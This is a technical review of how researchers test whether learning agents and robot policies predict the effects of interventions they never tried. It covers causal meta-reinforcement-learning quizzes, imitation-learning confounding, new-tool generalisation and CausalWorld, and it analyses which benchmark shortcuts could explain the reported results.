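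von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, use a related assumption to predict combinations of gene knockouts, which are experiments that switch off a gene in a cell. Each knockout shifts the cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, and the shifts of several knockouts add up. What the experimenter measures can depend on that state in a complicated way, so the measured effects need not add up at all. If the hidden state follows a normal distribution of known dimension, the measurements determine it, and the training knockouts move it in enough different directions, then the data fix the hidden state up to rotation. A further theorem says which new experiments the learner can predict. Write each experiment as a list of the knockouts it contains. The new list, measured from a reference experiment,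 must be a weighted sum of the training lists measured the same way. Data on gene 1 alone, gene 2 alone and untouched cells are enough to predict the double knockout.

A mismatch between the learner's predicted distribution for a held-out combination and the measured one would show that the assumption fails. On real gene data, the method did better than earlier deep-learning approaches but only about as well as a linear version of itself, so allowing for complicated measurements brought no clear gain there.

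von Kügelgen and colleagues also construct a case in which the learner recovers the hidden state completely and still can't predict a new action. There are three genes and a two-dimensional hidden state. Knocking out gene 1 shifts the state along one axis, and gene 2 shifts it along the other. Knocking out gene 3 does exactly what the first two do together, but the learner has never seen it. Everything about the hidden state is known, and the right prediction is one the learner has already made, for the double knockout of genes 1 and 2. It has no reason to give that prediction for gene 3, because the name "gene 3" carries no information about where the shift will go. It would need some description of the new gene that relates it to the familiar ones, and the further assumption that genes with related descriptions have correspondingly related effects.

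## Testing agents that may experiment before they act

A learner with no data on gene 3 can't predict what knocking it out will do, but it could find out with one experiment. Several groups have therefore tested agents that may experiment first. The agent gets a few steps to gather information about an unfamiliar system, then has to choose well when somebody intervenes in it.

These tests mostly use meta-reinforcement learning. Every training episode has a different causal graph, and the agent earns its reward on the final question. For the test, the researchers freeze the network's weights and switch to graphs it has never seen. The network can still adapt, because its internal state carries information from one step to the next, but it starts each episode without knowing the graph's links and has to learn them during that episode.

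### Four experiments and a quiz

Dasgupta and colleagues used graphs of five variables. Each possible link has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so there are 59,049 possible graphs. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the values stay fairly close to 0 when nobody intervenes. One variable without causes is always hidden from the agent and can act as a confounder. For the test, they drew 12 graphs at random, added every graph with the same structure under different labels, and kept all 408 graphs out of training.

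An episode has five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picks one of the four visible variables, the environment sets it to +5, and the agent observes the values of the others. In the fifth step, the quiz, the environment sets a randomly chosen visible variable to −5 and shows the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables is at −5 and the others average 0. Avoiding the −5 variable earns about 0. To earn more, the agent has to predict which variables will rise. Two Q-learning agents without memory scored −1.247 and 0.080, no better than these simple rules.

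The main agents used a recurrent network, which has a built-in memory. Each agent's score is an average over 1,632 quizzes, one for each visible variable in each test graph, and over eight separately trained copies of the agent.

In the observational experiment, the agent couldn't set any variables. The most successful version chose a variable and saw a case in which it happened to be at +5, like looking up somebody who exercises a great deal. Dasgupta and colleagues compared this agent with a calculated baseline that uses the exact correlations in the graph but treats seeing a variable at −5 as the same as setting it to −5. No strategy based on correlations alone can score higher than this baseline, but the agent did (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference). Its advantage came entirely from quiz variables that have causes of their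 own, where seeing and setting lead to different predictions. Agents that only watched ordinary samples did worse, though they improved when their episodes were four times as long.

In the interventional experiment, the agent's four choices actually set variables to +5. Overall, it scored only marginally higher than the best agent from the observational experiment (p = 0.06). The difference was clear when the hidden variable confounded the quiz variable with another (p = 10⁻⁵), which observation can't generally resolve.

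In the counterfactual experiment, the agent had to identify which variable would have been highest in its last trial if the environment had set the quiz variable to −5. To make this question meaningful, the environment reused the random noise from that trial. The noise matters when two variables would otherwise tie for the highest value. An agent trained on this task scored higher than the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), and the whole gain came from cases with such ties.

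In all three experiments, agents that chose what to set or look up did significantly better than agents that chose at random. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning without a built-in notion of cause.

### Remembering a result and flipping its sign

There is a much simpler way to do well in the interventional quiz. In these graphs every effect is proportional to its cause and every variable averages 0, so the effect of −5 is the effect of +5 with the sign reversed:

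E[Y | do(X = −5)] = −E[Y | do(X = +5)].

Suppose A raises B and lowers C, and C raises D, all with weights of size 1. When the agent sets A to +5, it sees B near 5 and both C and D near −5. If the quiz then sets A to −5, the agent can flip these signs and pick C or D for a reward of about 5. It doesn't need to know whether A affects D directly or through C.

The agent has four trials and four visible variables, so it can set each variable once and remember a result for every possible quiz. Noise of 0.1 is small compared with effects of 5. A program that only remembered the results and flipped their signs should therefore score close to the maximum, but Dasgupta and colleagues didn't run one as a baseline. Because the quiz uses −5, an agent can't succeed by repeating whatever was best at +5, but it can still succeed by flipping the signs of those results.

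Flipping would also reproduce two findings that look like signs of causal reasoning. Because it uses the results of real interventions, it would outperform an agent that only observes in exactly the confounded cases. It would also make chosen experiments look better than random ones. An agent that picks four times at random has a (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent, chance of missing any given variable, which leaves it no result to flip. An agent that sets each variable once in a fixed order avoids this without judging which experiment would be informative.

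The observational experiment is stronger evidence, because flipping can't explain its result. Flipping the values seen when X happened to be at +5 gives the values to expect when X happens to be at −5. The correlational baseline predicts those same values, so flipping could at best match the baseline's score, and the agent beat that score.

Even so, the agent had learned from interventions as well as observation. Every training episode ended with a real intervention at −5, and the reward depended on its result. Training could therefore teach the network which patterns of correlation go with which interventional outcomes in this family of graphs. In the set-up Dasgupta and colleagues describe, links also run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables. A network could learn that order in training and use it to identify which of two correlated variables might be the cause. This is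 useful causal knowledge, and the agent applied it to graphs it hadn't seen in training, but it would probably fail on graphs with a different order. For the question of whether agents can predict untrained interventions, the quiz intervention was new only in being paired with an unfamiliar graph.

The paper's supplement reports a test with nonlinear graphs, where flipping the sign of a known result gives the wrong prediction. In these graphs, a cause with value X contributes X + X², multiplied by the weight of the link. For a variable with a single cause and a weight of 1, setting the cause to +5 gives 5 + 25 = 30, and setting it to −5 gives −5 + 25 = 20. An agent that flipped the first result would expect −30. The interventional agent did well on these graphs and scored far above the best agent that only observed, so the networks can learn something other than flipping.

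Unfortunately, an agent could take a different shortcut here and pick whichever variable was highest in the trial, because the effect has the same sign at +5 and −5. One link further down the chain, the values are 930 and 420, so the ranking usually stays the same. The supplement's other test, with six variables and about 14 million possible graphs, produced the same order of scores as the five-variable test, but its graphs were again linear.

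The counterfactual result is harder to get by flipping, since the agent has to reverse the effect of the intervention while keeping the noise the same. Together, the experiments give good evidence that a network can learn to collect and use information about an unfamiliar graph. They don't show whether it infers the graph as a step toward its answer.

### Asking for the graph itself

One way to test an agent is to reward it for drawing the causal graph. Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022) did this in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, using linear graphs of three or four variables. At each step the agent either collects data, with or without an intervention, or adds, deletes or reverses a link in its drawing. At the end it loses one point for each missing or extra link and two for each reversed link.

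The first test was whether the agent could learn to make a necessary experiment. It had to distinguish a chain, in which X₀ affects X₁ and X₁ affects X₂, from a fork, in which X₀ affects both of the others. The two produced identical observations, and the agent could tell them apart only by intervening on X₁. The agent learned to intervene on X₁ and made no errors.

The main test used graph structures that were absent from training, and frozen weights. The figures are average numbers of corrections:

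| Method | Three variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| Best of three standard algorithms | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| Random graph | 4.43 | 4.80 |

With three variables, the agent was clearly better than the standard algorithms. A version that could only observe did worse, needing 2.6 corrections, so the interventions were helping. With four variables, the agent's lead was statistically significant but tiny, and the graphs it drew contained many errors. In the three-variable graphs, it made about 17 interventions per episode but, oddly, none on the second variable. Sauter and colleagues suspect that it had adapted to the particular mix of training graphs.

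An agent can't draw a graph just by flipping signs. But the test only covers finding the structure, because the agent didn't have to use its graph to predict or choose anything.

In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Annadani, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), the agent only chooses the experiments, and a separate, previously trained network infers the graph from the results. The agent trained on ten-variable systems in which every intervention fixed a variable at a value. One test used a new kind of intervention, which shifted a variable's average but left its usual causes in place. Other tests drew the graphs, mechanisms or noise from a different family, or used up to 30 variables. In all of these tests, which used synthetic data, the agent's experiments led to better graphs than random experiments did.

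However, the margins are modest. On graphs like those in training, the agent's ten experiments led to about 76 correct entries in the 10 × 10 table of possible links, against about 72 for random experiments. These graphs have about 30 links on average, so a table with no links would already have about 70 correct entries. In a simulator of gene activity, where about three quarters of the measurements are missing, the agent did no better than random experiments when there were more genes than in training.

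Newer work mostly extends these experiments. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes how meta-reinforcement learning has moved from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind language models, with some success on tasks slightly outside the training range. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) studies environments whose causal links depend on the current state. Its agent gets a bonus for visiting states where its estimate of the links is uncertain, and it intervenes to test individual links.

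But a larger network doesn't automatically learn a general method of causal discovery. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026), a transformer with specially constructed weights reproduces a known discovery algorithm step by step, including its mistakes. Ordinary attention models that had to learn the same steps did not carry them out reliably or transfer them to larger graphs. It remains an open question whether training can find weights like the constructed ones.

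### From watching to acting

All these agents have ready-made interventions, such as a button that sets B to 5. A robot has only movements, and it must learn which of them intervene on the thing it needs to change. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, argues that a good sign of causal understanding is the ability to watch something happen and then bring it about by different means. For example, a person who sees a falling broom hit a switch and turn on a light can later flip the switch with a finger.

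Lansdell began with the choice between a chain and a fork, this time with variables that switch on and off over time. An agent that saw only the undisturbed system couldn't distinguish the two. An agent learned to distinguish them within a few thousand trials if it could disturb the variables itself, or if somebody else disturbed them and a signal showed which one. In a second version, the agent saw the system as blurred, flashing pixels. It also succeeded there when disturbances occurred without a signal, but it needed close to 50,000 trials to match its performance in the other settings.

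The test of acting is an escape room on a 5 × 5 grid. Three walls have a button each, and one of the buttons opens a door in the fourth wall. For 20 steps the agent can only watch a white block bounce between the buttons, sometimes opening the door. Then it gets 10 steps, too few to try the buttons one by one, to move a grey block to the correct button and out through the door. Only the white block can move diagonally, so copying its path won't work. After about 200,000 training trials, the agent escaped on a high proportion of attempts.

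The agent did transfer what it learned by watching to its own actions, which is unusual because it hadn't pressed the button in that episode before it had to choose. But it needed only a short rule, which was to go where the white block was when the door opened. Training rewarded this rule directly, and each of the three buttons was the right one in many training trials. The white block also moved at random, so nothing confounded its position with the door. The result shows that training can teach an agent to make this transfer, but it doesn't show whether the agent would make it for a button that had never been the right answer.

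### Holding out a link

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, held out a causal link in roughly this way, but their agent learned by imitating recordings of an expert instead of by acting and receiving rewards. It acted for itself only at test time.

The graphs have five variables, A to E. In the first phase of each episode, the expert sets every variable once, to +4 or −4 at random, going through them in order from a random starting point. In the second phase, the environment specifies a variable to maximise, and the expert takes the best action. The agent, a transformer, learned to assign high probability to the expert's actions.

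D has no direct or indirect effect on E in any training graph. In the test graphs, D is on the strongest path to E, and in the hardest condition, setting D is the best way to raise E. So training never included a case where changing D changed E, or where D was the right choice when the goal was E. The agent also couldn't easily generalize from other pairs of variables, because each variable has its own fixed place in the network's input and its own actions.

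The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues then compared its choices in the second phase with the expert's and with four simpler strategies:

- repeating the trial that gave the goal variable its highest value;
- finding the trial that changed the goal variable most, and flipping the sign of the action if the change was downward;
- choosing the variable with the steepest overall correlation with the goal;
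- choosing the variable with the steepest correlation after controlling for the others.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched those of any of the four strategies. The second strategy, the sign-flipping shortcut, sometimes fails in this environment because each variable passes on positive totals in full but shrinks negative ones to a fifth. Suppose setting A to +4 raised E by 3, and setting D to −4 lowered E by 1. The flipping strategy would set A to +4 again because A produced the larger change. But the drop of 1 was a drop of 5 before shrinking, so setting D to +4 would raise E by 5. To choose D, the agent has to account for how the system treats positive and negative values.

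In a fully linear version, the simple strategies came closer to the expert, and the agent's lead over them was smaller. Lampinen and colleagues point out that observation alone can reveal the structure of a linear system if every variable has the same amount of noise. They varied the noise in their graphs, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues kept it fixed.

In further tests, the agent did much worse when it could only watch during the first phase. It also generalised less well when trained on fewer graphs. The main experiment used 1,277 different training graphs. With 428, the agent still generalised to some extent, but with 195 it did so poorly and began to overfit. An agent trained on linear graphs earned over 75 per cent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

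Another version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The agent correctly experimented on sets of five it had never seen anyone test. Lampinen and colleagues also built a visual game in which the agent has to discover whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. Agents learned to experiment in this game too, but they learned much better when training also required them to predict a verbal explanation of each result. A language model given worked examples in text did something similar.

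The held-out link is a stronger test than new graphs alone, but it doesn't make the final action new within the episode. Before the agent has to maximise E, it has already set D once and seen what happened to E, and half the time it used the same value it now needs. It could do well without working out which variables lie in between, by estimating each variable's total effect on E and correcting for the shrinkage, which none of the four simpler strategies does.

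Lampinen and colleagues say their result qualifies Pearl's argument that systems trained on passive data can't learn about interventions. The recordings contained the results of the expert's interventions, so the training data were passive only in that the agent hadn't chosen the actions.

### When an imitator takes its own actions as evidence

A model trained to imitate an expert can also mistake its own actions for evidence of what the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own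 choice as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half.

The location of the prize confounds the expert's choice with the outcome. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the outcome. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The first is right when the expert acts, because the expert's choice carries information about θ. An agent that doesn't know θ has to drop the factor P(a | θ) for its own actions and learn only from their outcomes.

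Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show what goes wrong when an imitator treats its own choices as the expert's. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the imitator tries a machine and wins nothing, it should lower its probability that this machine is the best from 0.20 to about 0.08. If it treats the choice as the expert's, it instead raises the probability to 0.33, because the expert's preference for the best machine outweighs the evidence from the loss. In one of their sample runs, an imitator that made this mistake played a poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid only five times. The three runs with the correct update had mostly settled on the best machine by the end.

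Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this repetition "latching". They prove that imitators that practise with their own actions during training can recover better from early mistakes than those trained only on recordings.

The severity of the problem depends on where the information about θ comes from. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on people who had heard the weather forecast and slowed down for ice. Without the forecast, the car may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road isn't icy. The researchers expect large errors when the expert's actions reveal much about θ and the outcomes reveal little, and small errors when the outcomes are informative.

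By this standard, experimenting at test time removes most of the difficulty in the graphs of Lampinen and colleagues. Their expert goes through the variables in the same way whatever the graph, so during the experiments P(a | θ) is the same for every θ and drops out of the first formula. The imitator therefore can't mislead itself at this stage by treating its actions as the expert's. The expert's later choices do depend on the graph, but by then the imitator has seen the effect of setting every variable, so its own choices add little to what it infers about the graph.

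The solution depends on having recordings of people who experiment as if they didn't know the answer. People recorded in their own home go straight to the right light switch, so the recordings contain no experiments to copy, and every action reflects knowledge that the imitator lacks. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings of this kind wouldn't help, because the confounding would remain. They propose letting the agent act during training and having an expert say what he or she would have done at each point, which requires an expert to be available.

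Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions: the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording, and each recording is infinitely long and covers every action in every situation again and again. Their practical method lets the imitator explore the environment to learn how the hidden fact affects outcomes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* extends this line of work to experts who know only some of the hidden facts and to hidden facts that change during an episode.

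Agents trained by reinforcement learning largely avoid the problem. Ortega and colleagues note that in the standard formulas, an action selects which outcomes are possible and is not evidence about the world. The agents that Dasgupta and colleagues trained learned from the consequences of their own choices, so there was no expert whose knowledge they could misinterpret.

### What to hold out and which baselines to run

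A test of this kind should hold out whole graph structures under every labelling, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, and also particular links, as Lampinen and colleagues did. If the claim is that the agent can infer effects from observation, the test should also include questions about a variable that was never the subject of a rewarded quiz in training. Otherwise, training may have taught the network the relevant effects directly.

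It also helps to include a question that the agent can't answer by remembering a single trial. Suppose A affects C only through B, and the agent can set A while C is hidden and set B while C is visible. If setting A to 5 moves B to 10, and each unit of B moves C by 3, the agent has to combine these results to predict that setting A to 5 will move C to 30. But if A might also affect C directly, these results aren't enough to predict C, so the tester has to rule out such links throughout training and testing or give the agent a way to check for them.

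The following baselines cover the shortcuts that can pass the existing tests.

| Baseline | Where it can do well without the graph |
|---|---|
| Repeat the action or choice that was best in the trials | Tests that allow the same values again, or where effects keep their sign |
| Remember the trial and flip its sign | Linear graphs with values such as +5 and −5 |
| Use exact correlations and treat seeing as setting | Quiz variables with no causes of their own |
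| Set each variable once, in a fixed order | Comparisons with agents that experiment at random |
| Estimate each variable's total effect on the goal | Any test where the agent has already tried the variable in question |

The last baseline is the most demanding, and neither Dasgupta and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues included it. It should get the same trials as the agent and learn the shape of the effects from the same training graphs. The tester should also run a player that computes its actions from the true graph, and report how much of the gap between the best shortcut's score and that player's score the agent closes. A small p-value doesn't measure this, because with enough episodes even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant.

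## Testing policies given new actions or altered surroundings

In many tests, the agent's policy is fixed after training, and the agent has to do well on its first attempt in a new setting, without experimenting. Researchers call this zero-shot generalisation, a name that covers two designs. In one, the agent receives new actions, as when someone puts a new gadget in the household robot's drawer. In the other, the experimenter changes the surroundings but not the agent's actions, as when the family buys a heavier pan and the robot has to lift it with the same arm.

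New actions and altered surroundings are easy to confuse. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026), a benchmark that subjects robot policies to 19 kinds of change, lists new object sizes and starting positions as "action perturbations", although the robot's actions stay the same. In causal terms, a new gadget gives the agent another intervention it can make. If someone else makes a pan heavier, they have intervened on its weight, and the test is whether the interventions the agent was trained on still work in a situation they were never paired with.

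Whether the agent practiced in the new setting also matters. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that work on transfer and meta-reinforcement learning usually allows several episodes of practice. Two recent methods that learn causal representations also allow it. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the agent collects a few samples and then either adjusts its model or adds new variables to it, for example when a game introduces enemies it has never met. In *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Huang (2025) trained a robot on 18 tasks and tested it on nine others, seven of which combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. The robot had 250,000 steps of practice on each test task, so its scores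 measure how fast it learns, not what it could predict beforehand.

### Choosing among tools the policy never used

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on one set of actions and tested them on another. Their main benchmark is a physics puzzle in which the agent guides a ball to a goal by placing tools, such as ramps, trampolines and fans, in its path. The benchmark has 12 kinds of puzzle and 2,111 tools. They used about half of the tools for training, a quarter for tuning the method and a quarter for the final test.

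A policy needs information about a new tool to choose it sensibly, just as a learner needs more than the name "gene 3" to predict that gene's effect. Jain and colleagues recorded what every tool does, including the test tools, in a separate scene without a puzzle. A script launched a ball at the tool from different positions, at different angles and speeds, and saved 1,024 of the resulting paths.

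A neural network then compressed each tool's recordings into a single list of 128 numbers, the tool's representation. It learned to do this by reconstructing each path from the tool's list and a second summary specific to that path, so the tool's list had to capture what its recordings had in common. The network learned only from the training tools, but could then compute a list for any tool with recordings.

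Finally, the policy learned to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. It received the game screen s and the representations c of the tools available in that episode, gave each tool a score f(c, s), and picked tool i with probability

π(i | s, A) = exp f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ exp f(cⱼ, s)

where the sum runs over the available set A. Because the same function scores every tool, the policy can handle a set it has never seen. A separate output chose where to place the tool. To stop the policy from relying on a few favourites, each training episode offered only a random selection of tools, and the policy earned a bonus for varying its choices.

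The method outperformed every alternative with unseen actions on six tasks: three tool puzzles, tower stacking, a maze and product recommendation. One alternative compressed each recording separately and averaged the results, and it scored worse in both training and testing. Another had the policy output a point in the space of representations and took the nearest available tool, and it also scored worse in both. A third trained an ordinary policy on the training tools and, at test time, replaced each tool it chose with the most similar new one. It did well in training but poorly with new tools.

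When Jain and colleagues left out the random selection of tools, training scores rose and scores with unseen actions fell. Leaving out the bonus for variety had a similar effect in product recommendation. In one of the puzzles, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match what the full method achieved without any practice on them. An ordinary policy that had already learned the puzzle with the old tools needed over 1 million steps.

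In the standard test, many of the new tools were familiar ones rotated at least 15 degrees from the nearest training tool. Performance declined gradually as the difference grew. A harder test held out whole classes of tools. The policy trained with tools such as ramps, trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans, conveyor belts and funnels. It still had reasonable success on three puzzles, but the gap between training and test scores was larger than in the standard test.

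In tower stacking, the agent chooses up to ten blocks from a set of shapes and drops them to build a tall, stable tower. The "recordings" are 1,024 images of each of the 810 shapes. The method coped with familiar shapes in new sizes, but it performed poorly when it trained on classes such as domes, arches and spheres and then had to build with cubes, cones and cylinders. Jain and colleagues suggest that the policy had seen too few classes of shape. A typical mistake was to start with a tall but unstable shape, such as a pyramid.

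### Learning a tool from five recordings

*Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025) reduced the number of recordings required for each new tool from a thousand to between five and nine. Its method links similar recordings in a network, so that each one helps to interpret the others, and also trains the system to identify which tool a recording shows. During policy training, it mixes each tool's representation with another's to represent in-between tools that don't exist.

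The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the ball reached the goal, first for this method and then for Jain and colleagues' method with the same few recordings.

| Recordings per tool | Push puzzle | Navigate puzzle | Obstacle puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 / 3 | 13 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 | 20 / 3 | 11 / 1 | 7 / 1 |
| 9 | 21 / 5 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 0 |

The improvement is large, but even the better method fails more than three times out of four. Alchihabi and colleagues say that the earlier work used 45 recordings per tool, but that work's appendix gives 1,024, so the reduction in recordings may be greater than they claim.

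Most of the improvement came from the mixing step. Without it, success on the push puzzle with five recordings fell from 23 to 7 per cent, while removing either of the other two additions lowered it only to 19 or 21 per cent. Mixing fills in the space between the training tools, so this result suggests that the policy handles a new tool largely by interpolating between the tools it was trained on.

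### What success with a new tool shows

Before the test, the agent has never encountered the new tools in a puzzle, but its data include recordings of what each one does to a ball.

This could still require a causal prediction. Pearl's rule for a new intervention applies if a tool affects the outcome only through the path of the ball. The recordings show which path the tool produces, and the agent can learn from the training puzzles which paths lead to the goal. An agent that combined the two would be predicting the effect of an action it had never taken.

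But the agent could also succeed by interpolation. If ramps at 30 and 60 degrees both score well on a certain screen, a smooth scoring function will probably give a high score to a ramp at 45 degrees. Interpolation is enough for product recommendation, where each product is a list of 16 random numbers and the chance of a click depends mainly on how well that list matches the user's. New products are drawn from the same distribution as the ones used in training.

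The way the policy places tools is another reason for doubt. In the standard version, the position depends on the screen and not on the chosen tool. An agent that predicted where the ball would go should put a ramp that sends it left in a different place from one that sends it right. Jain and colleagues also tried a version that took the chosen tool into account, and it did about as well. The policy might choose a place first and then a tool that suits it, but the result provides no evidence that it adapts its plan to each tool.

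The substitution baseline scored poorly, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the policy replaces each new tool with the most similar tool from training. The policy could still be blending the scores of several similar tools.

A better control would use a new tool that looks like one familiar tool but works like another, such as a trampoline with a dead surface that the ball rolls off as if from a ramp. The agent would get both a picture and recordings. If it tried to bounce the ball, it would be relying on appearance. Neither existing benchmark supports this test as it stands. In the tool puzzles, the standard representation comes only from the ball's path, so appearance can't mislead the agent. In tower stacking, it comes only from images, so no policy could distinguish a cube with a weight hidden in one corner from an ordinary cube.

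The look-alike separates appearance from behaviour, but a policy could still pass by comparing recordings. A test for this would use a new tool that behaves like a familiar one in most recordings but differs in the case that decides the puzzle. Suppose a conveyor belt and a ramp both usually send the ball to the right, but only the belt does so when the ball arrives slowly from the other side. If the recordings include such cases and the puzzle depends on one, a policy that goes by overall similarity will treat the belt as a ramp and fail. Jain and colleagues mention that their policy sometimes got a belt's direction wrong, so this test may well be hard for it.

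### Changing the blocks and keeping the fingers

The best-known test of the second design is *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020). In this simulation, a three-fingered robot moves blocks into a target shape, and its score is the fraction of the target that the blocks fill. The experimenter can set almost any variable, including the weight, size and position of the blocks, the goal, the friction of the floor and gravity. Each variable has two separate ranges, A for training and B for testing on values outside A.

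| Variable | Range A | Range B | Standard tests that change it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block weight | 15–45 g | 45–100 g | One in A, one in B |
| Block size (each side) | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm | One in A |
| Block's starting distance from the centre | 0–11 cm | 11–15 cm | One in A |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | None |

Another of the 12 standard tests changes only the goal's position, within range A. Weight is the only variable that is moved into range B by itself. The others enter range B only in combination, for example when the block's starting position and the goal change together. If an agent fails that test, you can't tell from the score which change was responsible.

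Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard algorithms on four tasks, under three training schedules. Under the first schedule, nothing changed. Under the second, each episode had a new goal from range A. Under the third, every variable took a new value from range A in each episode.

The agents learned to push, pick up and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. In the pushing task, agents trained with a fixed goal did badly when the goal moved, while those trained with varied goals did well. Agents trained with everything varying mostly learned nothing, in some cases even after 100 million steps, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a wide variety of interventions teaches an agent more about causes.

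Agents trained on the unchanging schedule did surprisingly well when the block started in new positions in range A. Ahmed and colleagues explain that these agents had pushed the block all over the floor during training. They had therefore practised moving it from those positions, even though no episode had started there, so the test was less novel than it seemed.

In *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) tried to give agents causal knowledge explicitly. They trained a network to predict how the scene would unfold after a change to the goal or the block's weight, and added the network's internal summary to what the agent observes. In the pushing task, this agent matched or beat three simpler versions in 10 of the 12 standard tests. All four did better in range A than in range B, and all did worse when the block's starting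 position changed, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding.

When He and colleagues transferred the summary from pushing to picking up, the new agent filled over 90 per cent of the target in training, against about 80 per cent for an agent without it. The summary clearly helped, but a fairer comparison would have used a summary from a network that had learned to predict only undisturbed episodes. That would show whether predicting the effects of changes was what mattered.

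### Surviving a change without predicting its effect

A policy can cope with a heavier block without any idea of what weight does, as long as it can see the block and correct its course. Take a policy that pushes harder the further the block is from the goal. Suppose each push covers a fraction c/m of the remaining distance, where m is the block's weight and c is 20 grams. After n pushes, the remaining distance is

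dₙ = (1 − c/m)ⁿ d₀.

After five pushes, a 30-gram block has less than 1 per cent of the distance left to travel. A 100-gram block, at the top of range B, covers only a fifth of the remaining distance with each push, but after 20 pushes it has about 1 per cent left. The policy would therefore score well in both ranges without ever representing the weight. It fails only with blocks lighter than 10 grams, which overshoot further with every push.

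In CausalWorld the agents have to manage in some such way because they can't observe the weight. Wang (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, describes the aim here as a single policy that works across a range of unknown changes. Wang trained agents to push blocks weighing 15 to 500 grams and tested them on a range about a fifth wider. An agent that started from a policy for a fixed weight generalised better than one that learned from scratch. Adding variables such as weight to the agents' observations could even make them perform worse, perhaps by distracting them from the block and the goal. An agent that predicted the effect of weight should have benefited from observing it.

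Training can also cover so many conditions that the test may be just another variation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes broadening the training conditions in this way as one of two general strategies. This is a sensible way to build a reliable robot, but success then reveals little about untried interventions. Some theorems link good performance across a wide enough range of changes to having a causal model, but they require far more than coping with a few heavier blocks.

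A tester can check whether a policy predicts the effect of a change by preventing it from correcting mistakes. For example, a robot could tap a block once and then wait for it to slide to a stop. On a floor with ordinary friction, if two blocks are given the same momentum, the one with twice the mass slides a quarter as far. The tester would train the agent on light blocks and test it on heavy ones, telling it the weight each time. The baseline would be a simple curve fitted to the training taps, since an agent that does no better may only be extending a trend.

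Failures can also be informative if the change makes the task no harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces more than 224 variations of Atari video games, most of which simplify the original. A person should do at least as well on the simplified games. If an agent does worse, it probably relied on some feature of the original game that didn't affect whether its moves worked.

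### Heavier mugs and identical cubes

The newest tests mostly examine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating recordings, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from rewards.

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier without changing their shape and indicated the added weight in the instruction or the image. In one task, a mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and appeared full of coffee. Six models attempted 23 tasks with the original and the heavier objects. Most lifted both in much the same way, and success rates fell with the heavier ones. Three models changed their movements, but Xu traced this to the new wording or the altered pixels. None of them lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do.

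The models had little chance to learn from the tasks themselves that coffee adds weight. The simulator gives every object the same density, so in the data used to adapt the models to it, weight depended only on size, and a full mug weighed no more than an empty one. They would have had to know it from their earlier training. Xu's result shows that they didn't apply such knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would fail to learn the effect of weight from suitable data.

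*PhyDEX* (2026) comes closer to the look-alike control. Its real-world test uses three 3D-printed cubes that look the same. One is uniform, one has a piece of metal near a corner, and one is hollow and light. Across the benchmark, the best vision-only model, GR00T N1.7, succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts on average. When the researchers gave the models each object's true physical properties, success rose by 12.5 per cent for GR00T N1.7 and by 24 per cent for ForceVLA, which also uses force readings. So, unlike Wang's agents, these models could make some use of the properties once they had them, and part of their difficulty was working out what the properties were.

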